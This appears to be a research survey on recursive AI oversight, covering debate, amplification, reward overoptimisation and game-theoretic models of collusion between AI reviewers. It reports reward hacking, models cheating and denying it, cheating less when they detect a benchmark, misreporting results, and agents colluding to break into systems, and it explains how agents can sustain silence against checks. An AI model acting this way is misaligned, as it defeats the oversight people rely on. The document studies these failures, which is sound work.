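# Cooperative equilibria and Goodhart failures in recursive AI oversight

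## Recursive oversight, proxy rewards and equilibria

Recursive oversight is a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, in several steps or levels, with human judgement at the base. Much of the literature treats it as part of scalable oversight. The need for it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model (the policy) produces an answer, a judge (a person or another model) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works only as far as the judge can tell good work from bad, and on many tasks no available judge can fully check the result.

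*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can do with them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to find. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some of these as "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that delayed.

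People also defer to a model they believe to be competent. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers from GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Participants who then researched the answers online grew more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Two simple aids, arguments for both possible answers and a structured research guide, gave no overall advantage, although the arguments helped when the model was wrong.

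### The basic designs

Iterated amplification starts with a human expert and a model. The expert splits a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the model and composes an answer from the replies. The model then trains to predict the composed answer. At first the model replies at random, so the expert and the copies together do no better than the expert alone. Once the model has learned simple answers, the expert can use them to build slightly harder ones, the model learns those, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the expert. The model needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of worked answers. The experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks in this way.

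The ideal limit of the procedure is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it as a machine that perfectly imitates how a person would answer a question if that person could consult the same machine, so that each copy consults another without end. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that a process defined through itself probably has many fixed points, meaning states that reproduce themselves, and that some of them might be weird.

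*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and its scores are used to train an agent. That agent helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which then helps with a third. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme depends on each of these jobs being easier than writing the novel. It also depends on the assessment covering every aspect of the work, because the new agent may push any unassessed aspect in any direction. The paper left open whether mistakes at one level grow at the next.

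In debate, two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements before a judge, who names a winner. Each system is trained to win. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, which two strong opponents have steered to the point that decides the choice, instead of surveying everything there is to know about the two places.

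In a looser arrangement, agents review one another's work, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls peer verification. One agent may review code that another wrote, or each may audit the other's records. Systems that automate scientific research similarly use critiques and votes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that agreement among the agents may reflect shared assumptions and mutual deference. An executable test is better evidence because its errors are less correlated with those of the agents under review.

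### What a limited judge can decide in theory

The best-known formal result about debate concerns how hard a problem a weak judge can decide. Complexity theory treats a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger, contains every such problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

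Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. A judge who only checks single answers can handle only problems in NP. Debate can handle more because the players alternate. Alice wins if she has some opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has some further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Logicians write this as a chain of "there exists" and "for all", and chains of polynomial length express exactly the problems in PSPACE.

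Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice states a total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again identifies a false part, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. Until then, the judge has only had to add and subtract. The judge now tests whether that number is prime, which a computer can do quickly. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

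Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments only analogies. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, whereas human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob must know which half-count is false, and finding out may take him as much work as counting the primes himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. Those protocols require the debaters to write out the full argument. Recursive debates avoid this requirement, but a dishonest debater can still use obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can locate.

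### The judge's score and the quality it stands for

Recursive reward modelling and debate both reward a model according to a judge's verdict. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification without a reward, training the model to imitate the team's answers, but they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the team and training the model to maximise it. Here J is the judge's score and V is the quality that the developers want. J is a proxy reward, a computable number used in place of V, which nobody can compute.

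The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Below, a Goodhart failure means that optimisation raises J while V stalls or falls.

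That definition is narrower than the slogan, since a measure can become much less informative without any such failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus an error, or J = V + E in our notation. They model optimisation as keeping only the outputs that score above some threshold m, and then raising m. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, and a > b. The average quality of the remaining outputs is then roughly m × a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, real quality makes up about three quarters of a very high score, on average. Average quality keeps rising with m, even though the correlation between J and V among the remaining outputs shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

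When E has a heavy tail, however, enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous quality, so a very high score is more likely to come from a judge's error than from excellent work. Average quality may stay below some ceiling however hard one optimises (the weak case), or it may fall to its minimum (the strong case). Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong case in which large errors go together with poor work. For one setting of its parameters, each doubling of the threshold cuts average quality to a quarter. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the judge will be under training, which depends heavily on how large its worst errors are and what kind of work they occur on.

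This model treats the errors as luck, and a policy in training does more than draw lots. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads into unusual territory where the old correlation no longer holds.
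- *Causal*: the policy increases something that merely accompanies quality, such as the length of an answer.
- *Adversarial*: an agent actively manipulates the proxy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed a policy learning to exploit the systematic errors of a weaker AI judge, which raised its score but lowered the share of correct answers. They could see the drop because they used mathematics problems with known answers. On tasks that call for recursive oversight, overseers can see the judge's score J but not the true value V.

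*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) places the gap between proxy and quality in the evaluator, whatever the optimiser intends, so none of this requires a scheming policy.

### Equilibria and payoffs

Once several trained systems take part, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do. In game theory, a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

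Suppose two agents, A and B, review each other's work. The payoffs here are invented for illustration. An agent that checks properly earns 2 points whatever the other does. An agent that approves without checking earns 3 if the other does the same, since both save effort and get their work approved. It earns 0 if the other checks, because the check exposes it. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

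| | B checks | B approves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **A approves unchecked** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

Mutual checking and mutual approval are both equilibria. An agent's payoff falls from 2 to 0 if it alone stops checking, and from 3 to 2 if it alone starts checking. Both agents do better under mutual approval, but the people who set up the review wanted them to check. Below, "cooperative equilibrium" means an equilibrium in which parties meant to check each other both gain by not doing so.

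The order of moves can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and responds as well as it can. A Stackelberg equilibrium pairs that response with the leader's best commitment. If A leads and commits to checking, B checks and A earns 2; if A commits to approving, B approves and A earns 3. Mutual approval is therefore the only Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) also use the concept constructively in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They make the debater who defends an answer the leader, because they can build the other side's winning strategy only once the first side's strategy is fixed.

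Debate is meant to remove the tempting cell by fixing the total payoff. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge's verdict eight times and give Alice a payoff of r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob 1 − r. Six votes for Alice therefore give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each payoff would make it zero-sum without changing the equilibria. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, so no change of strategies can benefit both. In the table, the cells add up to 4, 2, 2 and 6, so a change of strategies could benefit both players.

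The protection holds only if the players care only about these payoffs and cannot alter them. Irving and colleagues imagined a debater that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) says that simple debate is limited because advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

The outcome also depends on which equilibrium training reaches, if it reaches one. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This standard is demanding but sensible, since developers cannot choose where training settles. Training may also never settle. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, and are then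 beaten by a debater that has gone back to lying.

### Two failures and a disputed word

Judge hacking, in which a policy wins reward through the judge's systematic errors, needs only one optimiser, whereas a cooperative equilibrium needs at least two parties and can arise even when the judge is accurate. Judge hacking can happen as easily in a constant-sum debate as elsewhere, for example when a critic wins with objections that merely sound damaging. In the setting that Luo and colleagues study, agents receive accurate feedback on whether their verdicts matched the facts, but they still learn to approve work without the evidence that the rules require, because the work is usually right. A more accurate judge would help against judge hacking but would not reduce the incentive to approve work without that evidence.

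Many people would call the second failure collusion, but definitions of the word differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as secret collaboration between AI agents to get round a designer's rules or aims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no universal definition and defines collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it is hard to ascribe intent to simple ones. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition based only on the payoffs that agents actually obtain. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) explains that this definition leaves out secrecy and intention because the harm is the same with or without them.

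Some AI safety researchers hold that "collusion" is just a name for cooperation one dislikes. On this view, if a monitor reports a misbehaving agent to the human operators, the agent could just as fairly complain that the monitor and operators had colluded against it. Others reply that secrecy distinguishes collusion from other cooperation. An incident in July 2026 counts against that reply. Agents in an internal OpenAI security test used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commentators called this collusion, although investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people.

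The objection is right that the word "collusion" takes somebody's side. This matters little for oversight, because a check has a designer and a purpose, so one can ask whether the agents defeated it. Below, "collusion" means joint behaviour by overseers or agents that defeats the check they were meant to provide, whether or not they agreed on it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) makes this measurable by counting an episode as collusive when both agents accept each other's work although neither could have received the evidence that the rules demand.

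Agents in the bottom-right cell of the table collude in this sense even if they have never communicated about it. Agents can also collude outside that cell. For example, they may keep approving each other's work out of habit after the reward for it has ended, in which case the payoffs no longer explain the collusion.

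## How a judge's errors pass from one level of oversight to the next

A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge is a perfect copy of a human evaluator. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, called the worst cases siren worlds. Suppose a computer searches through possible futures for a city, shows the copy an hour-long presentation of each one, and picks the future with the highest rating. The copy rates every presentation as the person would. But the search covers an enormous number of futures, and an hour leaves most of each one unseen, so the winner may be terrible in ways that its presentation left out.

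Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* treats this as a particularly severe form of Goodhart's law. Developers with a perfect model of a person have, in a loose sense, complete knowledge of human values. They can still get a terrible result, because the person cannot tell which options satisfy those values and the model has the same weakness.

Armstrong's later "no indescribable hellworld" hypothesis would limit the damage. It holds that for every terrible option, some explanation would show the evaluator why it is terrible. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. If the hypothesis is true and developers have a trustworthy way to find defeaters, they can optimise against human ratings fairly safely. The evaluator would rate each option after hearing the best case against it, and a siren world would lose its high rating once somebody described what the presentation had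 hidden. In some versions of the hypothesis, the guarantee may cover only sufficiently bad options.

Demski considers the hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false. The argument for it is that we ought to be able to come to recognise a violation of our values, since otherwise it is unclear in what sense the values are ours. But the hypothesis requires only that an explanation exists, and that explanation might run to thousands of pages or depend on science that the evaluator would need years to learn. The hypothesis also does not rule out an equally convincing but false explanation of why an excellent option is bad.

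### Critics that answer to the same judge

The natural way to look for defeaters is to train a second model, a critic, to argue against each option. The critic needs a reward too, and the only one available is whether the judge finds its objection convincing. That is another proxy, with the same judge behind it. Demski calls the result "next-level Goodharting": the critic learns clever arguments that turn the judge against almost anything, and the developers have no independent record of which defeaters are real. (Demski's own way out assumes that bad arguments always have defeaters in their turn.)

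Suppose that a judge handles 99.9% of a model's answers properly, but the other 0.1% are wrong answers that it rates above any correct one. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n independent answers from the model and keep the one that the judge rates highest. They keep a wrong answer whenever the sample contains at least one of these misjudged answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A critic that exposes 90% of the misjudged answers lowers their rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

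| Answers drawn | Risk without a critic | Risk with a critic that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The critic greatly reduces the risk at 1,000 answers, but drawing 10,000 brings the risk back to its original level. In general, a critic that misses a share m of the irresistible answers lets developers draw 1/m times as many answers at the same risk. This is useful, but computing power tends to grow faster than critics improve.

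The table also assumes that the critic leaves good answers alone. If it instead persuades the judge to reject 90% of those as well, about 100 of 1,000 answers survive, and the chance that they include an irresistible wrong one is still 9.5%. Drawing 100 answers with no critic gives the same chance, so this critic is no better than discarding nine in ten answers at random. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge has a strong incentive to behave this way.

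Adding a second critic may not help much either. If it independently caught 90% of what the first one missed, the risk at 1,000 answers would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. But some answers get past the first critic because the judge cannot follow the objection to them, and a second critic with the same judge would fail on those too.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, each time an irresistible answer wins, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers, so their rate would start at 1 in 1,000 and rise.

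### Errors in iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

In iterated amplification, each model learns from answers built on the previous model's answers, so mistakes can accumulate even if nobody optimises for them. Suppose an expert builds each answer from five of the model's subanswers, one wrong subanswer makes the whole answer wrong, and the first model errs 1% of the time. About 5% of the expert's answers are then wrong. If each new model reproduces the error rate of the answers it learns from, the expert's error rate rises to 22% after the second round and 72% after the third.

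These figures are pessimistic, because an expert can check for mistakes. Asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if the mistakes were independent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same question, and voting doesn't correct a mistake they share. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on how many of them the copies share. The toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues provide little evidence about this, because their stand-in for the expert made no mistakes.

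According to a commenter on Demski's essay, iterated amplification needs a person who can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. Debate requires less of the person, who only has to verify individual steps, but a suitable tree of subquestions must exist and the debaters must be strong enough to find it. Even this weaker assumption includes the condition that the person never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right, which rules out irresistible errors by assumption.

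Recursive reward modelling adds optimisation at every level. In the fantasy-novel example, suppose the user gives higher scores to plot summaries that read smoothly. The assistant that writes them learns to smooth over contradictions in the story. The novel-writing agent's reward depends on what the user gathers from those summaries, so the agent is no longer penalised for contradictions, and it is rewarded for any change that makes the summary more exciting, even one that breaks the plot. The user's slight preference about summaries therefore leads to serious faults in the novels. Each added assistant helps the user but also makes errors of its own, which the writing agent can exploit along with the user's.

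### Informed oversight

Christiano argued that in any such scheme, an overseer can reward an agent properly only if it knows what the agent knows about its own action. He called this the informed oversight problem. For example, an agent asked for an original story may plagiarize one from an obscure book. The agent knows the source, but the overseer would have to search everything ever published to find it. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent can miss the copying, because detecting it requires a particular fact that only the agent has.

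Amplification is meant to help by making the overseer a team of models that together are stronger than the agent being trained. The team still needs the relevant facts. It could ask the agent, but in experiments by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely believed the action was allowed. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it.

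The team could also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Thaman (2026), who tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. When a model took an illegitimate shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit justification 72% of the time. An overseer can read these justifications, but models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving, so the overseer also has to judge whether the justification is sound.

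### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure in detail how the quality of a language model's answers changes as it trains against an imperfect judge. Real human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

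They measured optimisation by the distance d that the policy had moved from its starting point. Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves had these forms:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

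R is the gold score, α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both constants depend on the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

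For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance is the square root of this, about 1.2 for the best of 10 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000, so sampling a hundred times as many answers only doubles the distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at the best of roughly 1,400 answers and lose its whole gain at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further with a practical amount of compute.

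Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. These results date from 2022, the models were small by today's standards, and the gold score used as the truth itself came from a model. Still, developers can stop training when the gold score peaks only if they can measure it, and in recursive oversight they cannot. A good critic could raise the peak and move it further from the starting policy, but with enough training a policy could still pass it.

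### A legal model and the score meant to monitor it

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, observed a similar trade-off with a much cruder judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward measured citations, legal jargon and length, but not whether the answer was correct. Across three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7.2% at the end.

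After training, only 10.9% of the model's responses ended with the required "yes" or "no", down from 90% before. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit on a response, so responses grew until they filled the limit. Because the answer was supposed to come last, the limit could cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how much of the collapse was due to this and how much was a learned habit of avoiding commitment. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but this figure is based on only about 35 answers.

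A diagnostic called the Confidence Theater Score measured how lawyerly a response looked, regardless of whether it was correct. The score was not part of the reward, but training still raised it from 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1. Almost every response then scored nearly the same, so the score no longer helped identify which responses were correct. This happened because the score depended mostly on length, which was also the feature that the policy had increased most.

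The diagnostic registered the rise in lawyerly appearance that it was built to detect, but its score started so high that it had little room to increase. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. A second check in the experiment shows that independence is not sufficient. It tested whether citations had a plausible form, and all 12 case names that the software extracted from the trained model's responses passed. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times and looked like a memorised pattern. Only a lookup in a database of real cases could have settled whether these cases exist.

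The experiment used one model, one random seed and a reward that no careful developer would choose, so the size of the collapse means little. The experiment is relevant to recursive oversight because an AI critic or monitor that learned from the same judge as the policy is likely to share features with the reward in the same way.

### Reward-seeking after capability training

How much a judge's errors matter also depends on whether the policy takes the judge into account. A model that does what its developers intend would not exploit an error, even if doing so would earn more reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning produces such models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs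 about what the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests have trouble detecting reward-seeking because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a large collection of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. In one collection, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other collection reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each side preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

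The design depended on the conflict between the two authorities. In early trials that described only one authority, the models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please. After adding the conflict, they tested the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

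They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints also followed the grader more closely on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

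On the early checkpoint, both collections of documents also reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more salient in general. The coding results are evidence against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, because the models' responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little over the same run. The evidence that capability training made this model more reward-seeking therefore seems fairly strong, although the trend varied between evaluations. It applies less to released models, which go through further training.

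Released models from OpenAI and Anthropic now cheat rarely in at least one public test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. New models from other companies cheated more often. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

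These results are consistent with the reward-seeking study, because a reward-seeking model that expects the grader to punish cheating would also cheat less, at least when it expects to be graded. A small experiment suggests that this is possible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The test covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

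The same post contains an example of a judge's error passing up a level. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. On a first skim, peralice found the model's account of its work so convincing that the grader appeared to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had reported numbers different from those in its code. If peralice had stopped at the skim, a human would have wrongly corrected an accurate AI judge because they believed the model being judged.

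### Tired reviewers and later training

The calculations so far have treated the human judge's error rate as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. Reviewers who approve an agent's steps all day stop paying close attention and begin to accept explanations because they are fluent. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the model learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Such summaries and plans make careful review even less likely.

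In the earlier example, fatigue would raise the share of wrong answers that the judge finds irresistible. If that share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the risk that the judge picks such an answer as the best of 10 rises from 1% to nearly 10%. Critics and assistants trained on the tired judge's verdicts would inherit the problem.

This is a position paper, and it presents the feedback loop as a possibility without measuring it. It cites some evidence for parts of the loop, from research in which users took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user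 has to keep track of. The difference seems real, but it does not establish how quickly reviewers get worse or how much of the damage reaches the trained model.

One proposal is for developers to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer misses. This directly measures the reviewer's attention, and the result could prompt a break or a change of reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are themselves subject to Goodhart's law.

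## When players meant to oppose each other gain by cooperating

The calculations above assumed that a critic reports the flaws it finds. A trained critic learns to do so only if reporting flaws increases its reward, which depends on how developers divide the reward between the critic and the system it criticises. In 2020 Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher in game theory and AI safety, argued that debate works as a safety check only if the payoffs are fully opposed, so that one side gains exactly what the other loses. He thought that debate would very likely break under changes that look like obvious improvements, such as penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive or rewarding both when both propose a good solution.

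His argument starts with a powerful optimiser that gets a reward of 1 if a person likes its answer and 0 otherwise. With a second copy of the optimiser, the person can compare two answers, which is easier than giving one an absolute score. The developers can also reward the second copy for criticising the first copy's answer. The critic gets 1 and the answerer 0 if the person accepts that there is a flaw, and the reverse if not. Debate combines these arrangements, and its safety is limited by the strength of the critic's incentive to point out real flaws.

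### An objection that might confuse the judge

In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the debater has an even chance of winning if it stays silent, so silence is worth 0.5. If the extra 5% applies whenever the judge reaches a clear verdict, the debater wins 55% of those verdicts, which contributes 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 to the value of pointing out the flaw.

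Whether the debater should speak depends on how the debate is scored when the judge is confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0.5 to each side, it adds 0.05 to the value of speaking, bringing it to 0.545, so the debater speaks. If confusion means that both sides lose, speaking is worth only 0.495 and the debater does better to keep quiet. Its opponent benefits much more from the silence, because its expected score rises from 0.405 to 0.5. Both sides gain without having to agree or communicate.

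Kovařík did not show this arithmetic, and his conclusion depends on how one reads the 5%. If pointing out the flaw raises the debater's overall chance of winning to 55%, with the confused cases already counted, then pointing it out is worth 0.55 even when confusion earns nothing, and the debater does so under either rule.

The difficulty also arises with other numbers. The table shows how likely the debater must be to win a clear verdict before an objection is worth making.

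| Chance of confusing the judge | Needed if confusion is a draw | Needed if both sides lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 50% | over 55.6% |
| 25% | over 50% | over 66.7% |
| 40% | over 50% | over 83.3% |
| 50% | over 50% | never worthwhile |

When a draw earns each debater half the reward for a win, a debater has reason to raise any objection that improves its odds, however confusing. But if both sides lose in a draw, the debater holds back the objections that are hardest to explain, which often concern the flaws a person would be least likely to find alone.

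Rewarding a draw too highly causes the opposite problem. If each side received 0.6 when the judge was confused, two evenly matched debaters would both prefer that outcome to a clear verdict, so they would both gain by making the debate impossible to follow. Some later training experiments allow draws, which fits Kovařík's rule as long as each side receives half of the usual total.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already listed collusion among the obstacles to realistic debates. They wrote that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may face incentives of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Kovařík later advised designers to picture the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and to be wary of any change that would give such people a conflict of interest. He applied this argument only to debates that check whether an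 AI system's answers are safe, and said shared penalties might be useful elsewhere. Abram Demski's essay on debate reaches the opposite conclusion about zero-sum rewards.

### Repeated reviews

In Kovařík's example, an agent should expect to lose by objecting. Agents that meet repeatedly may also keep quiet about flaws even when they would gain by reporting them, as the invented model below illustrates.

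In every round, two agents, A and B, review each other's work, which always contains a flaw. An agent earns b if the other accepts its work and nothing if the other reports the flaw. Reporting a flaw earns the reviewer g. With b = 10 and g = 4, the payoffs for one round are as follows, with A's first.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **A reports** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

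A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 4 more by reporting, whatever the other does, because its choice doesn't affect what happens to its own work. So both report and earn 4 each, although both would have earned 10 by staying silent.

Now suppose the reviews continue indefinitely, and each agent values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff today, where d is between 0 and 1. Both use a grim-trigger strategy: stay silent until someone reports, then report in every round from then on. An agent that breaks the silence gains g once. From the next round on it earns g instead of b, so it loses b − g in every later round, and these losses are worth d(b − g)/(1 − d) today. Silence is stable if the gain does not exceed the losses:

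g ≤ d(b − g)/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ g/b.

With b = 10 and g = 4, silence is stable whenever d is at least 0.4. The threat to report is credible because once the agents expect reports from each other, reporting is each agent's best response.

One can also read d as the probability that there will be another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − d), and silence is stable if the agents expect at least b/(b − g) rounds. That is fewer than two rounds when g = 4, ten when g = 9 and a hundred when g = 9.9. Raising the reward for reports makes silence harder to sustain, but agents that expect enough rounds together can still sustain it at any g below b.

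A more accurate judge does not help in this model. Suppose the judge upholds a report only with probability p, and a failed report earns nothing and does not harm the other agent's work. The gain from breaking the silence falls to pg, and the loss in each later round falls to p(b − g). The factor p cancels, so the condition is still d ≥ g/b.

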